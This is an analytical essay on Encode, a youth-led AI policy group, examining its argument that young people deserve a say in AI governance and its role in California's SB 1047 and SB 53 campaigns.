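# Encode and the argument that young people should have a say in AI policy

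## What does Encode argue about young people and AI, and does the argument hold?

Encode is a US advocacy group that lobbies for laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Sneha Revanur founded it in July 2020, when she was a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose, California. Under its earlier name, Encode Justice, it was a youth movement whose high school and college students lobbied legislators and taught classroom workshops about AI. They reasoned that young people should help govern AI because they will live longest with its effects. *AI 2030*, which Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues published in May 2024, gives the fullest version of this argument. It makes 22 demands of governments and companies, to be met by 2030.

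Few people would object to the argument in that form. The harder questions are how much say young people should have and whether a group like Encode should be the one to exercise it.

### From a bail referendum to catastrophic risk

Encode began as a campaign against a California ballot measure, Proposition 25. In 2018 the state had passed a law to abolish money bail, under which an arrested person pays to go free until trial. The replacement relied on risk assessment, in which a statistical tool adds up points for traits such as age and past failures to appear in court, and officials use the total to help decide who goes home. The bail industry then gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, according to KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* (2020). A yes vote in November 2020 would replace money bail with the new system.

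Revanur objected to the tool. She had read an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which found that a similar tool was twice as likely to wrongly predict new offenses for Black defendants as for white ones. She told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in an interview reproduced on Encode Justice's *In the News* page, that she started with "20 or 30 kids", many from her own and neighboring schools. They phoned voters and joined a coalition of more than twenty groups. The coalition's statement, Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Opposes California Proposition 25* (2020), also rejected money bail but called the replacement worse because it would let judges hold people before trial without setting bail.

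The measure lost by 56.4% to 43.6%, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2020). Encode counts this as its first victory, though it is hard to know how much a few dozen students contributed to the 9.4 million no votes, since most law enforcement groups also opposed the measure. The result also left existing algorithms in use. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out afterwards that courts in 49 of California's 58 counties already used risk tools. Revanur later said that the tool would have come into play in pretty much all pretrial cases, but that is an overstatement. The state's own analysis, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25* (2020), describes automatic release within 12 hours for most people in jail on misdemeanors, with an assessment only for the rest.

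That analysis also shows that one tool counted youth against defendants by giving extra points to anyone under 22. Young defendants therefore had a direct and present interest in the measure, which would have strengthened the students' case. Looking back, Revanur gave a different reason for youth participation: "whatever the system is, that's the system that we're going to inherit".

Encode came to apply its argument that young people will inherit the consequences of AI to harms ranging from biased bail scores to human extinction. Its membership grew to 800 by the time TIME profiled Revanur in 2023, and to about 1,000 by May 2024, all under 25 and spread over 30 countries. Its agenda expanded from bail to facial recognition and school surveillance, then to disinformation and jobs, and from 2023 to the possibility that AI could help people build weapons or could escape human control. *AI Licensing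 for a Better Future* (2023), a letter to congressional leaders from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked for a federal licensing system and presented Encode's members as "a generation that will inherit the AI reality we are currently building". Revanur later told Techstrong, a technology news site, that her generation would "bear the consequences" of both revenge porn in schools and catastrophic threats.

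### What AI 2030 asks for

The platform came out on May 16, 2024, days before governments met in Seoul for an AI summit. Revanur, then 19, wrote it with Sunny Gandhi, Luke Drago, Adam Billen and Lysander Mawby, who were all 22. As of 2026, Encode lists Revanur as president and Gandhi and Billen as co-executive directors.

The 22 demands fall under five headings. Nine concern trust and human connection, including labels on AI-generated content, disclosure of AI in political advertising, and a right to opt out of chatbots and content feeds. Four deal with rights, including public impact assessments and independent audits. Three are economic, including a global fund for retraining workers, and two concern autonomous weapons and call for a treaty to ban them. The last four, on safety and cooperation, call for a global authority to set standards for the most powerful models, a research institute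 modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, a fairer spread of AI's benefits, and national rules that make negligent developers liable. Revanur told Quach (2024), in *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*, that the list was also Encode's own to-do list.

Fourteen of the demands in AI 2030 go to governments, five to companies and three to both. None of them mentions young people or asks for youth seats on advisory boards, a youth assembly or a lower voting age. This is odd for the main manifesto of a movement for youth participation, especially because Encode had asked for such seats a year earlier, when Revanur led ten youth organizations in a letter urging Congress and the White House to put more young people on AI oversight and advisory boards. AI 2030 presents youth as the reason to listen to its demands, but any well-informed policy group could have made them.

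The signatories are divided into two lists. "Today's Leaders" begins with Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science. It also includes people such as the economist Daron Acemoglu. "Tomorrow's Leaders" begins with the five authors, who make up half of the ten names shown. Another of the ten, Nicolas Gertler, was an Encode adviser. Youth support extended beyond this list. The Up and Up's *First look* mentions the youth-led groups Design It For Us and Voters of Tomorrow, and a Washington Post report that Encode reposted mentions student and youth groups from dozens of universities. Still, the layout suggests that the older signatories are there for their expertise and office, and the younger ones because they have a stake in the outcome.

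### Stake, duty and representation

In the opening paragraphs, Revanur and colleagues write that young people "have the most to gain — and the most to lose", that Encode "represents millions of young people across the globe", and that today's leaders must ensure that the next generation "inherits a livable future". Revanur connected two of these claims in an interview for the South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*, saying that her generation will "inherit the impacts of these technologies", and "so" world leaders "have a particular duty to us". Her argument depends on that inference. Having a stake, being owed a duty and representing a generation are different things, and each would justify something different.

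Having a lot to lose from a decision is a good reason to be heard and may be a reason to have a vote. It is not a reason for deference, which would mean that other people adopt your judgment in place of their own. Families who live below a dam have the most to lose if it fails, but an engineer who lives far away still knows more about the concrete. The families know what a flood would take from them and which warnings reach them in time.

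Encode's members do have knowledge of that sort. In a 2023 Washington Post article on the *In the News* page, Revanur complained that officials prize doctorates and years in Congress over "the credential of lived experience". Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on its AI Bill of Rights, recalled in the same article how the students had described facial recognition cameras in their school hallways. Lived experience is a real credential on school surveillance, but it is worth very little in judging whether a language model can help someone make a chemical weapon. An untrained 19-year-old and an untrained 70-year-old are equally ill-equipped to answer that question.

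Revanur's own change of mind illustrates the gap, because her view of the facts reversed while her stake stayed the same. In 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that in 2020 she had thought the main danger was people trusting AI that was not good enough. She now worries that society underestimates how capable AI will become.

The platform's own evidence also weakens the claim that young people have the *greatest* stake. Revanur and colleagues expect labor markets in the Global South to be "hardest hit" and write that low-wage workers "may be the most gravely affected". The wrongful arrests they cite affected Black communities. A few of their examples do depend on age, such as young people using chatbots in place of friends, or the algorithm that predicted British students' exam scores during the pandemic and penalized schools in poor areas. But much of the evidence is about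 differences in income, race or country, so a 50-year-old warehouse worker in Manila may well have more at stake than an American college student.

The claim that leaders have a duty to the next generation is probably the soundest, but it gives the least support for consulting young people. Parents owe a great deal to a baby even though they can't ask its opinion. A legislature of 70-year-olds could meet its obligations to the next generation by passing good laws without hearing from young people, and putting a teenager on every committee wouldn't guarantee good laws. The duty is to produce good outcomes, so it supports consulting young people only when leaders must do so to learn what they need, which will often be the case. Revanur made a better argument than the one from inheritance when she told TIME that lawmakers took decades to seriously consider regulating social media, even after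 its effects on young people were well documented. If leaders neglect their duty to young people when young people aren't involved, that is a reason to involve them, although the delay over social media may have had other causes.

Encode had a thousand members but claimed to represent millions. This is a representative claim, a claim to speak for a group whose members may accept it, reject it or never hear of it. It could be false even if young people have an enormous stake in AI and leaders owe them a great deal. Their right to a hearing would belong to each of them, including those who think Encode is wrong. To exercise that right on behalf of a generation, Encode would need something like an election, or a constituency able to dismiss its leaders, and the platform describes neither. Encode can speak for its members and argue its case as an informed group with a view, which is a respectable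 position but a more modest one than the platform claims.

### Who should have a say

AI 2030 cites no political theory, but its appeal to stakes closely resembles the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, state that if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it. Philosophers use the principle to ask who belongs in the electorate. Its main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to the people whom the law binds. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the all-subjected principle sympathetically but still find serious difficulties, which they suggest resolving by treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

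A 16-year-old in San Jose qualifies under either version, since California's laws both bind and affect her. California law does not bind a 16-year-old in Nairobi, but a model built by a Californian company may still affect them. Encode claims members in 30 countries and addresses "world leaders", so its argument needs the all-affected version.

In its plain form, though, the all-affected principle gives young people no special claim to a say, because AI affects nearly everybody. To make the size of the stake count, Encode needs a graded version of the principle, which theorists have developed. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, distinguishes the view that everyone affected should have an equal chance to take part from the view that influence should be proportional to stakes. He thinks proportionality fits better if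 democracy is a method of adding up interests. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a strict form of proportionality, in which the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects her interests, whatever her weight on other decisions.

That last condition is awkward for the youth argument, because young people's influence would then vary with each decision. Their votes might count for more than other people's on a retraining fund and the same on labels for political advertising, but they would count for less on an algorithm that rules on claims for elderly care. The critical paper *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that the principle excludes people as well as including them, and that if rights to participate rest on interests, it is not obvious that they should be equal.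 Anyone who argues for more influence based on the size of a stake has to accept less influence on decisions where the stake is smaller.

None of the 22 demands is for extra votes, and voters seem reluctant to make even small changes to the franchise. On the day Californians rejected Proposition 25, they also voted 56.0% to 44.0% against Proposition 18, which would have let 17-year-olds vote in primary and special elections if they turned 18 by the next general election. The all-affected principle does have some force here, since 16- and 17-year-olds live under laws made by people they had no part in choosing. Revanur was in that position in 2020. By 2024 she and her co-authors were old enough to vote, so they could use the argument only to seek a hearing beyond the vote that any adult citizen has.

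### A slow change and a sudden one

How much more young people have at stake than older people depends heavily on how quickly the harm arrives. Some invented numbers can illustrate this. They are not forecasts, and neither Encode nor the theorists use them.

Suppose AI lowers pay by 1% of today's level each year for 40 years. A 20-year-old who works throughout that period loses 1% of a year's pay in the first year, 2% in the second, and so on up to 40% in the fortieth, for a total of 820%, or 8.2 years' pay. A 70-year-old who plans to work five more years loses a total of 15% of a year's pay, or about eight weeks' worth. The younger person's loss is about 55 times as large.

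Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe in the fifth year that kills everyone, and that both people would otherwise live to 90. Both face the same risk of dying in it, but the younger would lose 65 years of life and the older 15, so their expected losses are 3.25 and 0.75 years. The ratio drops from 55 to a little over 4.

The table adds a 45-year-old with 20 years of work left and a 5-year-old who starts work at 20 and works for 40 years. Pay stays at its lower level after the fortieth year.

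| Age today | Slow change: pay lost | Catastrophe: chance of death | Catastrophe: expected years of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 years' pay | 5% | 4.0 |
| 20 | 8.2 years' pay | 5% | 3.25 |
| 45 | 2.1 years' pay | 5% | 2.0 |
| 70 | 0.15 years' pay | 5% | 0.75 |

The slow change strongly supports the youth argument, and the ratio is only part of the reason. An official who decides today will have retired long before the worst losses arrive. Encode's case for a hearing is strongest here, because people who escape the consequences of their own decisions need to hear from those who won't.

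The catastrophe would endanger the official as much as the student, and "inherit" is the wrong word for something that happens to everyone at once. But the 20-year-old student would lose more years of life, and so would get about four times the official's weight if stakes are measured in years, though equal weight if they are measured in lives. The all-affected principle in its plain form does not settle which measure to use. A disaster that left survivors in a ruined economy for decades would be more like the slow case.

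This is a problem for Encode, whose agenda moved toward the more sudden risks. Encode warned on its earlier website that the world could be "entirely unrecognizable" in ten years. The sooner that happens, the more of today's 50- and 60-year-olds will live through it, and the less the risk belongs to any one generation. People who expect rapid change have stronger reasons than their age to demand quick action from governments.

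The top row of the table raises a different problem. The arithmetic that gives a 20-year-old a greater stake than a 70-year-old gives a kindergartner a greater stake still, so people aged 19 to 22 do not have the greatest stake even by the measure that favors them most. If the change in the job market lasts, people born decades from now may spend their entire working lives under it. They cannot sign a platform, join Encode or object to what it asks for, so other people have to speak for them, and 20-year-olds share that duty with presidents. Encode's members may take the duty more seriously than most politicians do, but a child born in 2060 will not have authorized either Revanur or today's senators to speak for them.

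## How was the youth argument used in the campaign for California's SB 1047?

Encode's biggest chance to use the youth argument came in 2024, when it campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Encode's advocates argued that young people would have to live with the results, but they usually made this point in a sentence or two and focused mostly on the bill itself.

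### The bill and its co-sponsors

SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it to prevent "critical harm", which included the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction and attacks that caused massive damage (the threshold was $500 million, according to The Nation, 2024). Developers would have had to test their models for the ability to cause such harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. They would also have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and set up CalCompute, a public computing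 cluster for researchers and startups.

SB 1047 would have required much less than the licensing system that Encode had asked Congress for in 2023. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that companies would not need permission to train or release a model and would assess their own risks.

In California, a bill's co-sponsors can include outside organizations that formally back it and help negotiate its text, while in most legislatures a co-sponsor is another legislator. SB 1047 had three such organizations, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*: Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on catastrophic risk, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that co-sponsoring the bill put Encode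 "in the room" for many of the negotiations, though she credited Wiener with steering them.

The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, traces CalCompute to the economic group and assumes that the Center for AI Safety supplied technical expertise. It describes Encode as teenagers who wanted AI policy to include the voice of youth, and doesn't mention any clause they worked on. On this account, Encode's contribution to the coalition was its youth. Encode's own writing during the campaign gives a different impression.

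### What Encode argued

The bill's co-sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, counted more than 100 youth leaders among its supporters in their joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The release lists them between 120 employees of AI companies and a group of trade unions, as one of many constituencies. The count shows that organized young people wanted the bill, but it gives a governor no reason to weigh their support more heavily than anyone else's.

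Sunny Gandhi, then Encode's vice president of political affairs, made the youth argument in a 2024 CalMatters commentary, *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*. Most of the piece discusses the bill's content and its opponents' motives. It then turns to social media, whose unregulated growth Gandhi blamed for mental health crises and election interference, and to polls. The argument from age comes near the end, where Gandhi wrote, "My generation is the one that will inherit the world shaped by today's decisions," and concluded that young people "deserve a say".

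This is the inheritance argument of AI 2030 in its plainest form, and it doesn't favor either side of the debate over SB 1047. A 22-year-old startup founder who thought the bill would ruin California's AI industry could have used the same sentences to ask for a veto. Gandhi also used youth differently, by presenting a "digital native" who was optimistic about technology and resented being taken for a Luddite. That probably worked better, since opponents were portraying the bill's supporters as enemies of innovation.

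The argument from age took up even less of Gandhi's next text. In August 2024, eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi published her own statement against it. Gandhi replied to them in *Setting the Record Straight*, which has 24 paragraphs. In one, Gandhi speaks for "those of us who will inherit the consequences of your decisions" and cites social media as a case where Congress acted too late. Nearly all the others are about Congress's failures or the details of the bill.

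House Science Committee Democrats had claimed that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not exist yet. Gandhi answered that the bill contained no such requirement and that NIST, the federal standards agency, had in any case published guidance in July. The Democrats also argued that open models, which anyone can download and modify, give small firms access to markets and that SB 1047 endangered this openness. Gandhi pointed out that anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying such a model would take over responsibility for its safety from the original developer.

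The author's age has no bearing on whether any of this is right. Gandhi seems to have recognized this, urging the Democrats to listen "first and foremost" to Bengio and Hinton, "the experts who laid the very foundation for the field". For a bill about testing whether models can help make weapons, expertise was a better guide than the lived experience Revanur had appealed to earlier.

Revanur did not mention her age in an article she wrote with Jason George, an actor in *Grey's Anatomy*. They published it after the legislature had passed the bill, and it appears on Encode Justice's *In the News* page. It opens with social media, whose harms people understood only when "the platforms were entrenched and the problems endemic". The rest explains the bill's provisions on testing, safeguards, accountability and transparency, and compares them with safety rules for cars. They wrote that "the people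 have a stake and a voice" and that the risks "affect all of us". For sudden catastrophes, which would affect people of all ages, this is more accurate than saying that young people will inherit the consequences.

The social media precedent supports the bill better than the argument from age does, because it gives a reason to act before the harm is complete. Young people can also speak about social media from experience. But social media is a single case, and its harms were gradual and visible, while SB 1047 addressed disasters that had not happened. Parents used the precedent too. In September, ParentsTogether Action (2024) wrote to Newsom that families were "always playing catch up" with threats to their children, including social media.

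Encode also sought support well outside its own age group. George sat on the national board of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the policy writer Dean Ball, who disliked the alliance, credited Encode with recruiting more than 100 of the union's members. The Verge reported that the union's president, Fran Drescher, and 12 national board members signed an open letter to Newsom. Joely Fisher, the union's secretary-treasurer, urged Newsom to sign the bill "for humanity and his legacy". Another board member, Sean Astin, wrote separately that no other bill would regulate the largest language models.

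The actors brought fame and a union. The campaign's advice to letter writers, *How to help pass crucial AI safety legislation*, describes Californians, parents and people who don't usually engage with technology issues as "especially helpful". This also suggests that youth was not the quality organizers wanted most.

On the day of the veto, Gandhi again invoked young people, saying AI was too powerful to be released in a way that lets "youth inherit a world bearing the costs of what gets broken". The statement also warned of damage to the financial system and the power grid. Encode's statement differed from its partners' in the same release by raising what young people would inherit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cited experts' warnings, and Economic Security California Action blamed the industry's money and cited the wishes of voters.

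### Support among young and old

The polls don't suggest that SB 1047 divided Californians by generation. Support doesn't appear to have been noticeably lower among older people, although most of the polls need careful reading.

Gandhi told the House Democrats that 77% of likely California voters supported the bill. The CalMatters commentary put support for the bill's core provisions at 82%. A Guardian article that Encode reposted counted six statewide polls that gave voters arguments for and against the bill and found strong majorities in favor, but it acknowledged that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted all six. Opponents published their own poll, whose question was so loaded that Astral Codex Ten parodied it as asking about a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would devastate innovation.

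The most useful poll came in September, when supporters and an opponent worked on the wording together. It found 62% in favor and 25% against, with support 15 points lower than in the campaign's favorite poll. Astral Codex Ten reports strong support among both "youth" and "elders", and among Democrats, Republicans and tech workers.

Strong support in both age groups could hide a gap of several points, but it is hard to reconcile with a conflict between generations. A Change.org petition, *Governor Newsom*, described parents and young people as "especially concerned" about AI. That may be true, but people with different levels of concern can support the same bill. Gandhi described the divide to the Guardian as a "moral chasm between Silicon Valley and Main Street", which fits the polls much better than a divide by age.

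Broad agreement helped the bill but weakened one reason for giving young people a special hearing, which is that older people would otherwise overlook what the young want. On SB 1047, most older people seem to have wanted the same thing. Young organizers could still have helped turn that agreement into pressure. By the co-sponsors' count, more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign the bill, but the count has no breakdown by age.

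### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024. Wiener's office announced the vote as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, while the roll call on the bill tracker FastDemocracy shows 48 votes in favor. The Senate then gave final approval by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so supporters had enough in the Senate but were at least five short in the Assembly.

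Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wrote that regulation should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

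Newsom wrote nothing about young people or later generations, but he accepted the lesson that Encode drew from social media, agreeing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He also rejected the view that California had no role. The remaining disagreement was about which models to regulate and how, and the youth argument doesn't help with either question.

Supporters doubted that these were Newsom's real reasons. Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said he would have welcomed the criticism while the bill could still be changed. Astral Codex Ten found no group that opposed the bill for exempting small models, and blamed the influence of wealthy investors. If Newsom meant what he wrote, Encode needed a better answer on small models. But better arguments of any kind might not have saved the bill if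 the veto was due to investors' influence.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Newsom announced a group of expert advisers on the day he vetoed the bill. Its members included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, and the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. Wiener used those recommendations as the core of a new bill, SB 53, which Encode also co-sponsored and Newsom signed that September.

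The new law requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have. San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers* described it, while it was still a bill, as a transparency measure rather than a liability measure. Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. An earlier version also required third-party audits to check whether companies were following their own plans. Revanur called this requirement "very central" to the original bill and said that Encode had to negotiate it away. The new law also omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. Without audits, the state depends much more on what companies choose to disclose and on employees willing to contradict them.

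That makes the whistleblower provisions more important. SB 53 gives employees a secure channel for reporting dangers to the state government, and it covers internal deployment, which is a company's own use of its models. A company may run its most capable model internally for months before the public hears of it. Revanur said that industry tried to remove this part and that it survived "primarily" because Encode and its allies negotiated hard. She is not a neutral witness, but her claim is specific and plausible. She credits advocates who knew enough about AI safety to understand why internal deployment matters, and people of any age could have that knowledge.

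SB 53 also casts some doubt on Newsom's stated objection to the first bill. In 2024 he warned against focusing on the biggest models, but a year later he signed SB 53, which applies only to companies that make at least $500 million a year, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Encode told CalMatters that his office had helped shape the final amendments, so by then the bill's authors knew what he would accept.

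In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Revanur responded to the skeptical view that SB 53 passed because it was weaker and because new reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, had already alarmed people. She called these "fair critiques" but argued that SB 1047 had a "delayed payoff". The first campaign had assembled a coalition, built a relationship with Wiener's office and made legislators familiar with the idea of regulating the most advanced AI. It had also attracted enough of Newsom's attention that he convened the experts.

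The last of these is her best evidence. Newsom announced the expert group when he vetoed SB 1047, and the group's report supplied the core of SB 53. He had little apparent reason to convene the group then without a bill to reject, so SB 1047 very likely did help lead to SB 53.

The skeptic is probably right about the political climate too. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reported that Anthropic, a leading AI company, supported SB 53 on the grounds that it would formalize what it and others already did. A law that requires companies to continue their existing practices meets less resistance. The bill also went through three Senate committees in the spring of 2025 without a vote against it, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). But those votes came before the experts' report, so they are weak evidence about how easily the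 final text would have passed in a different year. A milder bill might have become law in 2025 even if nobody had written SB 1047, though this can't be tested.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the youth argument. The polls tested arguments about the bill, and the floor votes followed months of simultaneous pressure from scientists, unions, actors, parents and students. To isolate the effect, a researcher could show some voters or legislators a case for the bill from a 20-year-old activist and others the same case from a 50-year-old engineer, then compare their responses. Revanur doesn't rely on the argument in her own account of the campaign. She listed her work as "wrangling labour unions and Hollywood actors", coordinating letters and negotiating text.

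By the end of the SB 53 campaign, Encode was endorsing a different argument about young people. Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), which Encode signed with other youth groups and several parents' organizations, urged Newsom to avoid the harms of "letting social media run unregulated over our children for over a decade". A year earlier, Gandhi had written about "my generation" and asked for a say. The letter instead used a parent's phrase, "our children", and called on adults to protect young people, which they could do without consulting them.

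## Is the youth voice persuasive in its own right, or is it used by others?

Encode has had plenty of praise, some for its proposals and some for its members' youth. Audrey Tang, a signatory who was finishing her term as Taiwan's digital minister when AI 2030 came out, told the South China Morning Post that she was drawn to its "comprehensive approach to ethical AI development", which would have been a reason to sign whatever the authors' age. Neil Zhu Xiaohu, founder of the Centre for Safe AGI (artificial general intelligence) and one of two signatories from mainland China, gave a reason that does depend on age: "Young people should be heard".

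In a forum post announcing the AI 2030 platform, a supporter wrote that "the most exciting part" was that the coalition was "explicitly youth inspired and led", but also thought AI policy had lacked a list of requests that experts agreed on. Encode used its authors' age as a selling point too, giving signatories a ready-made social media post that described AI 2030 as "the world's first youth-authored AI platform".

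Politico's "the Greta Thunberg of AI", the best-known compliment to Revanur, describes her role but doesn't mention her proposals. Politico called her this after Encode and nine other youth groups published an open letter in 2023, according to The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur '26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*. The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* had already compared her to Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, when she was 16.

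Scott Alexander's tribute to Encode on Astral Codex Ten is half teasing. He wrote that a documentary-maker should snap Encode up as an inspiring story, and that he could not imagine how good it would look "on their college applications". Ambitious teenagers do have reasons of their own to run a campaign, and Revanur told 80,000 Hours that she had "all the hallmarks of a Bay Area teenage striver". But mixed motives don't make an argument wrong, and the lobbyists on the other side were paid.

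Youth also counted against Encode. Revanur told the South China Morning Post that members had faced "age bias" that affected how people saw their work. Even an acquaintance who defended them to the same newspaper qualified the praise, calling them "fairly well-qualified, for their ages". Being young seems to have brought Encode attention more reliably than credibility.

### Hart's ladder

Adults can wrong young speakers through tokenism or instrumentalization. Tokenism means including people for appearance while giving them no influence on the decision, as when an official invites a student to a panel for the photograph and then disregards her. Instrumentalization means using someone's voice to serve an end that is not their own. If a company wrote a student's testimony and got the law it wanted, she would have had influence, but on the company's behalf.

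The psychologist Roger Hart set out a scale for such cases, an eight-rung ladder of children's participation, in a 1992 essay for UNICEF, the UN children's agency. On the bottom three rungs, which he called manipulation, decoration and tokenism, children don't really participate. They might carry placards they don't understand, or sit on a panel with no choice over what to discuss. On the fourth rung, adults assign children a role but inform them properly, and on the fifth, adults consult children. On the sixth, adults start a project and share the decisions with children. On the seventh, children start and direct the project themselves, and on the eighth, they start it and share decisions with adults.

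Encode's position on the ladder has varied with the project:

| Project | Who started it or wrote the text | Closest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Proposition 25, 2020 | Revanur, aged 15, recruited other students | 7: children start and direct |
| White House AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | Officials wrote it, with advice from Revanur | 5: adults consult |
| AI 2030, 2024 | Five authors aged 19 to 22 | 7, though all five were adults |
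| SB 1047, 2024 | Senator Wiener, who negotiated with Encode and others in the room | 6: adults start and share decisions |

None of these belongs on the bottom three rungs. Encode could also turn its allies down, which makes it more than decoration. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that it keeps "bright lines" around what it will support, and that its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks whether the child-safety bills its partners propose conflict with free speech. But Calvin, a law graduate, was 29 in 2025, so his vetting is better evidence of Encode's independence than of young people's.

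The ladder also works better for Encode's leaders than for its ordinary members. Kashyap, a high school student and chapter director, told Boston University that he had lobbied congressional offices in person and oversaw more than 40 chapters. That is a lot of responsibility for a teenager, but it doesn't show whether he or those chapters could have rejected one of Encode's positions.

### Display without influence

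Critics use the term "youth-washing" for youth participation that mainly produces a photo-op, as Niclot does in *Dangers of 'Youth-Washing'*. Niclot was the youngest member of the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body to the EU. The Ethics Blog describes a similar pattern among youth groups that work on drug-resistant infections, which are often invited to meetings but rarely influence the outcome.

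It is hard to tell whether this happened to Encode. Revanur has mostly complained about exclusion and bias, not empty invitations. The White House consultation is the most likely case. In Drollette's *Interview with Sneha Revanur, "the Greta Thunberg of AI"*, for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Revanur said she had advised officials on the AI Bill of Rights to make sure its principles "reflected youth priorities". When the project stalled in 2022, Encode contacted senators to revive it. She welcomed the result but called it "merely a blueprint" because nobody could enforce it. An administration can take credit for consulting students on such a document, but the adults it consulted got the same one, so this is weak evidence that officials treated young people worse than anyone else.

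The media's interest in Revanur's age is easier to see. Only one of Drollette's twelve questions was about a specific policy, and the last was about how she fitted activism around classes and exams. Revanur still used the interview to ask for binding rules. She also resisted being portrayed as a lone prodigy, pointing to the 900 students "around me".

Young people are most persuasive when they know something that officials don't. *AI Is Changing Teens' Lives* (Fischer, Harrison and Figueroa, 2026) draws on interviews and discussions with dozens of teenagers and AI developers. Fischer was a high school senior. A New York measure requires companion chatbots to notify users that they are talking to AI, but many teenagers said such notices were easy to ignore. They preferred prompts that steer users toward other people or offline activities. Most also said that banning chatbots for minors wouldn't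 work on its own, and the article warns that many minors would get around age checks and might end up with worse products.

A legislator could use this information and test it, for example by measuring whether a notice changes what teenagers do. Fischer and colleagues want young people involved from the first draft of a policy to its evaluation, with pay and safeguards. They concede that teenagers may lack the technical and mental health expertise such decisions require. This concession makes their case more credible and limits it to policies on which teenagers have relevant experience.

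### Who pays for Encode

A group can have influence and still serve its donors. In 2023 Revanur told Politico that Encode's main funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. That October, InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, listed Encode's other funders as America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations and individual donors. Encode was then also a project of Future Incubator, which handles money for youth activist groups and advises them.

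Tax documents for 2024 show that Encode received $125,000 from Hopelab, part of the wider Omidyar network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. Two major Democratic donors run the foundation. Encode's current *Donate* page also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Archewell Foundation, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

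The published lists of Encode's funders suggest that it took up extreme risks before donors worried about those risks gave it money. Encode was already warning about catastrophic risks in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute was not among its listed funders. This is decent evidence that such donors didn't steer Encode toward their cause, but the lists may be incomplete, and Encode wrote a joint letter with the institute that same year. Donors can also influence a small group without asking for anything, because its staff learn which projects win grants.

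Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at the leading AI companies. It accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees and says it has received some from employees at every one of them. The rule deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't mention investors in AI companies. Encode also names the foundations that fund it without giving amounts, so an outsider can't tell from the page how much it depends on any one of them.

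### The OpenAI subpoena

Encode had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, supporting some of his arguments against the company's conversion to a for-profit business. OpenAI sought more information through subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents. In August 2025, during negotiations over SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought one to Calvin's home at dinnertime. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself.

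Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill before going public in October. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with SB 53.

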